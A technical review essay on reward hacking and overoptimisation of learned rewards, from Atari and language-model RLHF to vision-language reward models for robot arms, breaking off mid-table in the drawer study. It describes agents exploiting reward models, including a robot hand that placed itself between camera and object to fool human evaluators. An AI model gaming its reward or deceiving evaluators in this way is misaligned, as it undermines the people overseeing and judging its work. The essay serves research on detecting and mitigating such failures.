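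The frozen reward caused no comparable collapse in the other six Atari games, so freezing made exploitation possible but not inevitable. Updating the reward model could not make up for labels that differed from the score. In Montezuma's Revenge, human annotators marked down clips in which the character died, although the game doesn't deduct points for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they favoured clips in which the player hit the ball, and the agent sometimes missed the ball on purpose because the restart gave it an easy hit.

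### A hand between the camera and the object

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes another case, in which a robot hand fooled the evaluators themselves. The hand was trained to grasp an object using the evaluators' comparisons of video clips. It moved between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object, and the evaluators preferred those clips.

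The reward model had correctly learned what the evaluators would say. More labels from the same camera would have repeated the mistake. OpenAI fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. The lines gave the evaluators better evidence, as the tug on the door did for Huang and colleagues' robots.

When a program generates the labels from the true score, the labels are always correct, so the experiment can't reproduce this failure. Most of the measurements below have this limitation.

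### Reward against distance

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how long a learned reward can be optimised before doing so starts to cause harm, using language models of the GPT-3 generation. Because human labels are expensive, they replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a frozen proxy and checked the policy's answers with the gold model.

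They used two kinds of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, without any training of the policy. The other method was reinforcement learning. To measure how far either method had moved the policy from its starting point π₀, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL distance:

KL = E[ log( π(answer) / π₀(answer) ) ]

The average is over answers from the new policy π. If every answer π gives is 100 times as likely under π as under π₀, the distance is log 100, or about 4.6. For best-of-n, the distance depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 samples and about 10 for 60,000.

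With d for the square root of the KL distance, the gold reward followed two simple curves:

best-of-n: R = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly it bends back down. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

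The formulas show where to stop optimizing. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that d. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it peaks at 1 with about 150 samples. At 22,000 samples it has fallen to 0.75, although the proxy's score for the chosen answer is still rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that d.

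Part of the shortfall comes from noise. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus an independent error, selecting for high proxy reward also selects for high error. If both are normally distributed, with a variance of 3 for the gold reward and 1 for the error, 4 extra points of proxy reward bring 3 points of gold reward on average. This kind of noise slows the gain but never turns it into a loss. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

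Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the policy could move further before the gold reward began to fall. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. The gold reward peaked at almost the same distance for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, though the comparison covered only these two sizes. Gao and colleagues also warn that the curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate their reward.

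*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train the policy directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. With quality measured by GPT-4's judgements, the curve's error was half that of a quadratic curve. Over-optimisation can therefore occur even without a separate reward model.

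### A reward that never misleads

A stricter demand would be that the proxy never rewards a change for the worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the returns under the two rewards. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and an increase in the proxy return can never lower the true return.

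In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable. If one set of rooms scores higher than another under this proxy, it contains at least one more of the rewarded rooms. The kitchen can add at most 1 to the value of the other set, so the higher-scoring set is never worse for the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values twice as much.

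The first proxy is safe only because the robot either always cleans a room or never does. If it can also act at random, it could clean the attic on one day in ten, which earns 0.1 under both rewards. Cleaning the kitchen every day earns 1 under the owner's reward but 0 under the proxy, so the worse policy scores higher under the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if the policy may choose its actions with any probabilities, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or treat them all as equal. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as the weights. Each return therefore rises fastest in a fixed direction as those frequencies change. Unless the two directions are exactly the same, some small change raises one return and lowers the other. Considering only policies that score nearly as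 high as possible on the proxy doesn't help, because such changes still exist among them. With a finite list of policies there may be no such change, and a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

Almost every learned reward fails this test, including those that worked well in six Atari games. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a reward as hackable even when the only policies it misranks are ones that training would never find, such as one where a dishwashing robot happens to solve climate change. The theorem also doesn't quantify the loss. The researchers still advise treating a learned reward as a tool for producing a policy in a controlled setting, and testing that policy before using it.

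*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition of reward hacking. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, such as typical human driving, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. A learned reward can avoid reward hacking under this definition, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the repaired rewards covered by its main theorem do. The resulting policy can still be far worse than the best one available.

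### A small average error and a total loss

A reward model's low average error on familiar data, like a classifier's high test accuracy, doesn't guarantee that an agent trained on it will do well. In a made-up game, for example, the agent spends 99% of the recorded play fighting enemies, which is truly worth 1 per step, and the reward model gets this exactly right. The agent spends the other 1% moving in and out of a doorway, which is worth 0, but the model gives it 2. The model's average error on the data is 0.01 × 2, or 0.02. An agent that maximises the learned reward will move in and out of the doorway all the time and earn no true reward. Its regret, the gap between the best possible true reward and its own, is 1 per step, the largest the game allows.

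Halving the share of doorway play in the data halves the measured error but leaves the regret at 1. If a behaviour makes up a share p of the data and is worse than the best behaviour by an amount g, the model will rank it first after overrating it by slightly more than g, which adds only about p × g to the average error. A low average error therefore guarantees a good policy only if it is below p × g for every bad behaviour the policy could adopt. For behaviours missing from the data, p is zero, so no error is low enough to rule them out. This assumes that the policy can concentrate on one behaviour and that the model's errors can fall anywhere. If the data covered every behaviour well, a small average error would be enough.

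In language models, the same gap appears between reward models that look equally good. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size. They pretrained five networks that differed only in their random seed and trained each five times on the same preference data. On held-out summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on both tasks with human preference data, at every model size. Reinforcement learning against one of the reward models increased the disagreement.

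Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that two proxies with the same validation loss are about equally robust to optimisation. Both results can be right, because optimising against equally accurate models may make a policy worse at a similar rate but push it towards different answers.

### What a KL penalty repairs

A common safeguard is to subtract a penalty for distance from the starting policy:

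maximise E[learned reward] − λ × KL

A larger λ keeps the policy closer to its starting point. In the made-up game, the reward model scores the doorway 1 point above fighting, so if the agent starts out playing like the recordings, the best policy under this rule multiplies the odds of flickering by exp(1/λ).

| λ | Share of steps spent flickering | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.97 |
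| 0.5 | 6.9% | 0.93 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 0.004 |

A strong penalty prevents the collapse, but the reward model still rewards the doorway more than the alternatives. The penalty would also limit the use of good discoveries. If a brilliant manoeuvre also made up 1% of the starting play, and the model correctly gave it a reward of 2, the penalised policy would use it exactly as often as the doorway.

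Rare exploits are also closer to the starting policy than one might expect. Moving entirely to a behaviour with a starting share of p requires a distance of log(1/p), which is 4.6 for one in a hundred and only 13.8 for one in a million. The penalty relies on the reward model being reliable near the starting policy. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that people have usually labelled answers from some other source, so the reward model may be wrong from the beginning.

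Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked like early stopping in their experiments. At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold reward was the same with and without the penalty, though they suspected that this depended on their training settings. If so, a good stopping rule should do as well as a penalty. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) stopped training when a detector found signs of reward hacking. With an ordinary reward model and a 7-billion-parameter language model, this won more comparisons judged by GPT-4 than a KL penalty did. Unlike a KL penalty, which applies to every departure from the starting policy, the detector doesn't constrain the policy until it finds signs of hacking.

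### Five reward models instead of one

If equally good reward models make different mistakes, one may overrate an answer that the others do not. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a setup like Gao and colleagues' with five proxy reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The scores in this table are made up, and the variance is multiplied by 0.5.

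| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Off topic, fools one model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Long-winded, fools all five | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The mean ranks the off-topic answer above the decent one, while the two cautious rules rank it below. Coste and colleagues also ran a version with 25% of the labels reversed, to imitate disagreement between human annotators. With best-of-n sampling, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single model. The two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation up to 12,500 samples, but the mean did over-optimise when the labels were noisy.

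Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not remove it. Adding a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) removed the rest without a noticeable loss in performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 for the same effect, which reduced performance considerably. So the two remedies work better together, because the ensemble catches errors on which its members disagree and the penalty limits how far the policy can move towards errors they share.

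None of the rules helps with the long-winded answer in the last row. Eisenstein and colleagues, who used preference data from people instead of a gold model, found several such errors. Policies trained for helpfulness overused a formulaic answer format. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for quality. Every member of the ensemble had the same bias, so the members did not disagree. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did better than ensembles like Coste and colleagues', whose members shared one, but they did not eliminate these errors.

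Pretraining five models takes a lot of compute, and much of the later work has tried to reduce the compute ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs whose members share most of their network and designs that average the parameters of several reward models into one. These designs may have a drawback, because the more the members have in common, the more likely they are to make the same mistakes.

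### When new labels help

Continued labelling attacks the problem from the other side, by raising the share p of an exploit in the data as the policy uses it more. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their curve. If people label new answers and train a new reward model k times at equal intervals along the way, the final gold reward rises by

β × d × log k

under the assumption that α and β stay the same each time. Every doubling of k adds the same amount, so the second reward model brings as much as the third and fourth together. The estimated gain comes entirely from the β term, and new labels do nothing about the part of the shortfall that comes from ordinary noise.

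*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF with a gold model as the judge. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds, and it never disappeared. Restarting the policy from the original model in each round was the most robust choice, but it limited how much the policy could improve. The agent that failed in the Atari experiments had also started again from scratch, but it had no further labels to correct it.

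New labels can also make a reward model worse. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) studies agents whose observed reward contains a bonus for undesirable behaviour. A reward model that kept learning from those observations would learn the bonus, so the paper's comparison method freezes the reward model after an initial phase. Freezing was sufficient when the model had already learned the true reward in that phase. In a test environment called Absent Supervisor, it had not, and the agent exploited the reward and its performance collapsed. In the simulated control tasks, one training run repeated the Atari pattern, with a predicted return far above anything achievable and a collapse in true performance. Because only one run was affected, the average loss was small and not statistically significant.

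So updating a reward model is better than freezing it when the new labels are more reliable than the old model, as they were when a program read the Atari score. The new labels also have to change the model enough. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (October 2026) retrained a reward model on exploits that a language model had discovered in clinical counselling and creative writing, and the hacking continued. The reward model's score on the usual test set rose from 78.48% to 78.61%, but that test would hardly show a change in how the model scores a few unusual behaviours.

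The method that did help leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts separate penalties for the exploits found so far. It adds and revises these penalties during training. Training could then continue for longer and produced better answers than with the reward model alone. The experiments covered one task at a time, and the method can penalise an exploit only after it has appeared in the policy's answers.

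## General-purpose visual reward models for robots

Singh and colleagues had to collect 80 new photographs and train a new classifier for each robot task. A vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text and answers in text, could remove this step. It is trained on so many pictures and documents that it can often answer questions about unfamiliar scenes. Given a video and an instruction such as "pull the drawer out", it can estimate whether the robot succeeded, so a single reward model could serve any task that people can describe.

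Du and colleagues proposed an early version in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023). Their method asks a vision-language model whether the robot has completed the task and uses its yes-or-no answer as the reward. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) calls this the simplest of several approaches. Other approaches ask the model for the percentage of the task completed, or measure how closely a video of the robot resembles a demonstration. Several groups have since trained such models specifically to score robot videos.

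### Failures made from successful demonstrations

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each model receives the instruction and a video of the whole attempt, and outputs a score from 1 to 5. A 1 means nothing relevant to the instruction has changed, a 3 means good progress with a major requirement unmet, and a 5 means the final scene meets every requirement.

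Lee and colleagues took most of their videos from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations by 22 kinds of robot. They gave every demonstration they used a score of 5, so a model trained only on these could fit the data perfectly by always answering 5. They also used videos from RoboArena, a project in which people score robot policies on tasks of their own choosing. These videos include natural failures, but all come from one type of robot.

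To get failures from the other robots, Lee and colleagues altered the demonstrations in two ways. First, they paired videos with different instructions. A video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot becomes a partial success if the instruction says to put the pepper on a shelf, and a complete failure if it says to clean the pot. Second, they cut videos short without changing the instruction, so that the pepper never reaches the pot. GPT-5 mini described each video and planned the false instructions, a small language model wrote them, and GPT-5 mini then rejected examples whose score did not fit. The finished training set had 45,072 examples.

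On a test set covering many robots, the 4-billion-parameter model trained with these artificial failures was off by 0.845 points on average. Removing the shortened videos from training raised the error to 1.075, and removing all the artificial failures raised it to 1.450. On the RoboArena videos alone, the error stayed near 0.8 in all three cases, so training on natural failures from one robot did little to improve the model's accuracy on others.

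But a shortened demonstration still shows a competent robot on its way to success. A policy in training may well knock the pot over or hide it from the camera with the arm, and a shortened demonstration never shows either. VICE, by contrast, took its examples of failure from the policy it was training.

Robometer, another general-purpose reward model from 2026, learns partly from comparisons between attempts, as the Atari reward models did. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) says that Robometer estimates progress during an attempt, whereas RoboReward gives a single score at the end. The paper criticises both models for relying on expert demonstrations.

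### Five points instead of yes or no

Lee and colleagues chose the five-point scale after an experiment on three simulated tasks. They trained one model to predict success or failure, one to predict progress as a continuous number, and one to predict progress in five steps, then used each as the reward for a policy. Both progress rewards worked nearly as well as the simulator's own success signal, while the learned success-or-failure reward did much worse. The researchers preferred five steps to a continuous number because people can label the steps more consistently.

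A progress score has the drawback of rewarding near misses. An arm that always stops at a score of 4 gets most of the available reward, and it may have to risk dropping the object to earn the last point.

In the same simulator, reward models with a lower average error on held-out videos produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. But the reward models were an untrained model and copies saved at different stages of training, so the result mostly shows that a well-trained reward model beats a half-trained one. It is only weak evidence against the argument that test accuracy is a poor guide to how well a reward model will train a policy.

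The training method also gave the learner little opportunity to exploit the reward. It began with a policy, trained on demonstrations, that turns random noise into movements. Reinforcement learning adjusted only the noise fed into this policy, so the arm was limited to movements the policy could already produce.

### Accuracy on 2,831 videos

For their benchmark, Lee and colleagues had a person check every test example and discarded those with a doubtful score. They compared 22 models, including their own two and the leading commercial models of late 2025. The table gives the average distance from the correct score for some of them.

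| Model | All robots | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion, without the robot training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

GPT-5 mini may have placed second partly because it helped make the test, filtering out artificial failures whose scores did not match its own judgment. On RoboArena, where people assigned the scores, the ordinary Qwen3-VL model did slightly better than GPT-5 mini.

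Error also varied widely between robots, which the averages don't show. The best model's error was 0.100 on one set of pick-and-place videos and 1.394 on videos of two arms handling a towel. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained for robotics, came eleventh overall.

This measure's main weakness for reinforcement learning is that it treats all errors of the same size alike. A model that scores two-thirds of the videos one point too low has an average error of 0.67. A model has the same average error if it scores five videos in six exactly right and gives the sixth, a complete failure, a perfect score. The first model would probably still be usable as a reward, but the second could train a robot to fail at the task.

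### A monkey, a drawer and a mistaken 5

Lee and colleagues then trained a real robot arm on two tasks that RoboReward had not been trained on, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and opening a drawer. They used the same cautious training method as in the simulator. The arm practised each task for 6,000 steps, which amounted to at least 85 attempts, and received a reward only at the end of each attempt.

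| Source of the reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the gap between 50% and 75% is only five successes and could be due to chance. The gap between RoboReward and Gemini on the monkey task is harder to attribute to chance.

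Lee and colleagues looked at videos that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 had scored wrongly. In one, the gripper missed the handle and collapsed beside a closed drawer, but the model gave a 5. When they asked it to describe the video, its description had the fingers closing around the handle and the arm pulling. The model gave a 2 to a video in which the drawer did open, and its description ended with the gripper about to grasp. In a third video, the arm was still holding the monkey above the towel, but the model gave a 5, the score for a finished placement.

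In all three cases the model identified the objects correctly but got the outcome wrong. Lee and colleagues suggest that it fills gaps in what the video shows with what usually happens in such a task. If so, false positives will occur when an attempt looks like the start of a successful one, and a partly trained policy makes such attempts all the time.

Even so, the arm's success rate on the drawer task rose from 10% to 45% after training on Gemini's scores, so a reward with such errors can still be useful. The success rates don't show whether the errors led the arm to exploit the reward on the monkey task or just left it with too little to learn from.

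### Telling exploited rewards from weak ones

Schroeder and colleagues tried to separate these two kinds of failure on a larger scale. They trained robots on 40 tasks, in four simulators and on a real arm. The policies started from random movements, with no demonstrations, and their only reward came from the reward model. This is much harder than Lee and colleagues' test, because a random policy almost never succeeds and nothing keeps it close to sensible behaviour.

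Their own reward model, SOLE-R1, estimates progress throughout the attempt. It receives the instruction, the first image, the latest few images and its own previous estimate. It writes a short explanation of what has changed and then gives its new estimate as a number between −100 and 100.

Demonstrations supply most of the model's progress labels. In real videos, an image's label depends on its position in the recording, so an image halfway through a demonstration counts as half finished. To show progress being lost, Schroeder and colleagues play some stretches backwards. In simulation they can do better, because they can insert random actions into a demonstration and see what happens. They then compute progress from the gripper's distance to the object and the object's distance to its goal, weighting the two differently for each task. Hand-written rewards therefore helped to train the model,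 although nobody has to write one for a new task.

Policies trained with SOLE-R1 as the reward model reached at least 50% success on 24 of the 40 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini. Policies trained with Robometer or RoboReward almost never succeeded, except on a few tasks in the Meta-World simulator. RoboReward may have done worse here than in the drawer experiment because of the starting policy. A random policy rarely gets far enough to learn from a single score at the end.

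For the models that estimate progress during an attempt, Schroeder and colleagues compared perceived success (the highest progress the model estimated) with true success (as judged by the simulator or experimenter). GPT-5 and the Gemini models failed mainly because learners exploited their rewards, so perceived success was high while true success was low. When SOLE-R1 failed, both were usually low, which means its reward was too weak.

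They also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and classified the main error behind each failure:

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a success that had not happened | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Gave credit because the scene looked nearly right | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Could not tell an object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
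| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

These are shares of each model's failures, so they don't show how often each model failed. The errors in the top two rows tend to produce false positives and account for 60% of GPT-5's failures but only 24% of SOLE-R1's. When it was unclear whether the gripper was holding an object, SOLE-R1 usually gave a low score. This made the model harder to exploit but also withheld rewards for steps the policy needed to learn.

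Schroeder and colleagues retrained SOLE-R1 without parts of its training data to find out where this caution came from. Removing the written explanations made the rewards flatter and noisier, so more policies failed for lack of a signal. Removing the simulated failures but keeping the reversed videos substantially increased exploitation. The policies found positions that looked close to success, such as hovering beside an object, and the reward model scored these positions too highly. Reversed demonstrations, like RoboReward's shortened ones, show only situations that a competent robot passes through.

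### The nut that never reached the peg

Gumbsch and colleagues showed a learner exploiting its reward in Assemble-Nut, a simulated task in which a robot arm has to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. The reward came from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, used without further training. At every time step, the model received the task description and five images from the attempt so far, and output 1 for success or 0 for failure. The predicted reward rose during training, but the arm never put the nut on the peg.

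The reward model tended to signal success too early, while the arm was still lifting the nut. Gumbsch and colleagues tested it on demonstrations cut off at every possible point, so they knew which clips showed a finished task. It classified 5.3% of the unfinished clips as successes, but only 0.6% of the finished ones. So on these clips, an arm on its way to the peg earned more reward on average than one that had finished.

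Their remedy, Demo2Reward, uses the demonstrations to rewrite the instruction and leaves the model itself unchanged:

1. Cut a few demonstrations, three in the simulated tasks, into clips that end at every time step, and label each clip as finished or unfinished.
2. Run the reward model on the clips with the current instruction and record its mistakes.
3. Give a second vision-language model a labelled demonstration, the error rates and five of the mistakes, and ask it for a better instruction.
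4. Keep the new instruction if it scores higher on the clips, then repeat, for 100 rounds in all.

The score adds the share of unfinished clips that the model rejects to 0.01 times the share of finished clips that it accepts. Cutting the false-positive rate by one percentage point raises the score as much as going from recognising no successes to recognising all of them. An instruction that makes the model answer 0 for every clip, rejecting them all, scores 1.00, close to the perfect score of 1.01. The search sometimes gets stuck on such an instruction, so Gumbsch and colleagues run it ten times and keep the best result.

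The rewritten instruction for Assemble-Nut is to check whether the grey nut sits fully on the red peg with no visible gap, and to ignore partial placements. The table shows how error rates changed on four tasks.

| Task | Unfinished clips accepted, before → after | Finished clips accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Put a can in a container | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Assemble-Nut | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
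| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |
| Fit a square nut on a square peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |

For the can and the square nut, the new instruction removed the false positives but produced more false negatives. The difference between the average reward for a success and for a failure fell from 0.74 to 0.69 for the can, and from 0.32 to 0.07 for the square nut. Policies trained with the new instructions still did better on both tasks, although the change would have been harmful if the errors were random. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that false positives do more harm, and the likely reason is that these errors were not random. With the old instruction, a policy could earn reward by picking up the can, which is easier than putting it in the container.

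In these later experiments, the reward came only at the end of each attempt, and the policies also learned from demonstrations. On four Meta-World tasks, Demo2Reward beat every other learned reward that Gumbsch and colleagues tried, and raised success by up to 40 percentage points. On one task, pushing a mug under a coffee machine, it came close to the simulator's own reward. On a real arm putting a lid on a pot, it matched a hand-written test of the gripper's position, and after about 100 attempts its success rate was 20 percentage points higher than the uncorrected model's.

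RoboReward did not produce a useful policy on the Meta-World tasks. Gumbsch and colleagues tried rescaling its scores and counting only a 4 or 5 as success, with no consistent improvement. They suspect that a model trained on videos of real robots doesn't transfer well to this simulator. Using a larger vision-language model didn't help much either, and giving the original model a demonstration alongside each attempt made the policies worse.

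The zeros in the table make the corrected rewards look safer than they are. Gumbsch and colleagues measured them on the same demonstrations they had used to choose the instruction, and every failure in that set is an unfinished part of a successful attempt. Some of the instructions are also odd. One describes a blue stick as red, apparently because the model perceives it that way. Another, for closing a box with its cover, gives a reward when the gripper has lifted the box off the table and a green dot is visible on top. A policy that lifted the box would satisfy this instruction without closing the box. Policies trained on it still did about as well as those trained on more sensible versions, presumably because they moved much like the demonstrations.

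### Raising the threshold for success

A simpler way to reduce false positives is to require more confidence from the reward model. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask a vision-language model whether an attempt succeeded, and count it as a success only if the probability the model gives to "yes" is above a threshold α. Raising α makes the reward model more conservative, and they report that this substantially reduced false positives.

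The effect is easiest to see with made-up numbers. Suppose a robot makes 500 attempts, of which 100 succeed:

| Threshold | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Genuine share of accepted attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 60 | 6 | 91% |

The higher threshold loses 30 real successes and removes 54 false ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how easy it is to collect more attempts. Guo and colleagues could discard some successes because most of their attempts took place in a world model, a neural network that generates video of what would happen if the robot made certain movements. In each of two rounds, the robot made 50 real attempts at each kind of task, such as scooping peanuts or wiping a whiteboard, and the world model generated another 500. People labelled the real attempts, and the reward model, which Guo and colleagues had trained further on the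 first round's labels, selected successes from the generated ones. The policy then learned to imitate the successful attempts from both sources.

Success rates rose by 39.2 percentage points over the starting policy, and Guo and colleagues attribute 11.6 points of this to the generated attempts. Their policy only imitates accepted attempts, for two rounds, so it has little opportunity to learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Training a policy against the same reward model for thousands of updates could produce failures that score 0.99, which no practical threshold would remove. On a five-point scale, the mistaken 5 for the closed drawer would pass even the strictest cut-off.

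The threshold also can't correct mistakes in the video itself. Guo and colleagues took 50 recorded interactions, 20 of which had failed in reality, and replayed them in the world model. After they trained the world model further on expert demonstrations alone, it showed 11 of the 20 failures as successes. A perfect reward model would have accepted all 11, because the generated video showed the task succeeding. When they added the policy's own attempts, including its failures, to the training data, the world model showed only one of the 20 failures as a success.

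## A robot rewarded for opening the wrong drawer

When Gumbsch and colleagues' arm kept lifting the nut without placing it, the problem was visible because predicted reward rose while true success did not. An exploited reward can go unnoticed when true success rises too. In *CRITICHACK*, an October 2026 preprint, Luo, Xu and colleagues used the reward model Robometer to train a robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The arm got better at opening the middle drawer, but it also became much more likely to open the upper drawer instead.

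### One policy, two rewards

The starting policy had learned only from demonstrations. In the simulated cabinet, the upper drawer starts partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 millimetres open. It is a wrong-drawer failure if the middle drawer opens less than that and the upper one has moved out by more than 20 millimetres. All remaining attempts are other failures, and in most of these the arm achieves little. Each attempt is classified from the simulator's record, which the reward model never receives. Of the starting policy's 512 test attempts, 88 were successes (17.2%), 72 were wrong-drawer failures (14.1%) and 352 were other failures.

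Robometer estimated the probability that an attempt had succeeded from eight images, and five training runs used that estimate as the reward. Five more used the simulator's completion signal, which measures how far the middle drawer has opened. Each run had 5,040 practice attempts, and the reward models stayed frozen throughout. Luo and colleagues also did three runs with RoboReward and three with Robometer's own published training recipe.

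| Reward | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Wrong-drawer failures increased more in each of the five Robometer runs than in any of the five completion runs. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because only two of the 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five separate the results this completely. Three more runs with each reward gave similar results.

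The published recipe comes from *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026). It penalizes the policy for every step, rewards it for predicted progress and ends the attempt once Robometer's estimated probability of success passes 0.6. On a separate set of drawer attempts, the estimate passed that threshold in 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of successes. Liang and colleagues had already found this kind of error in RoboReward, which often gave its top score when a robot picked up the wrong object. On one of their real-robot tasks, Robometer raised success from 20% to 85%, while RoboReward raised it to only 55%.

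The success figures also include attempts in which the arm opened both drawers. Across all eight Robometer runs, success rose by 10.0 points, and about half of that rise came from attempts that also pulled the upper drawer out by more than 20 millimetres. With the completion signal, about a quarter of the rise came from such attempts.

Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a real arm, without further training, in front of a cabinet built to match the simulated one. Each row of the table covers 120 trials, split across three training runs for the trained policies.

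| Policy on the real robot | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The trials leave the size of the effect uncertain. The 95% interval for the difference in wrong-drawer failures between the two trained groups runs from about 4 to 25 points. The difference in success between them could easily be due to chance.

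### Easy failures hide the hard ones

Robometer passed the two checks people usually make when they train a robot on a learned reward. In a test before training, it separated successes from failures, and during training, the robot's success went up.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common measure of how well scores separate successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts.

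Most of the failures were easy ones, though. Robometer separated successes from the 352 other failures with an AUROC of 0.914. Against the 72 wrong-drawer failures, its AUROC was only 0.539, barely better than a coin toss. The overall figure is an average of the two, weighted by the number of failures of each kind:

(352/424) × 0.914 + (72/424) × 0.539 = 0.850

If Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the second term would be zero and the overall AUROC would still be 0.76.

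Part of this happened with a second starting policy, which had already trained on learned rewards and faced a different drawer layout. Luo and colleagues collected 20,992 attempts by this policy and by policies trained from it. The overall AUROC was 0.813, but the AUROC between successes and wrong-drawer failures was 0.372, which means the wrong drawer usually scored higher. Of the 16 highest-scoring attempts, 13 were wrong-drawer failures. The average error that Lee and colleagues use to rank reward models could hide the same problem, because it also depends on the mix of failures in the test videos.

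Luo and colleagues rescored 3,584 recorded attempts with different instructions to find out what the scores depended on. The table shows Robometer's mean scores.

| Instruction | Attempts that opened the middle drawer | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| "Open the middle drawer" | 0.679 | 0.619 |
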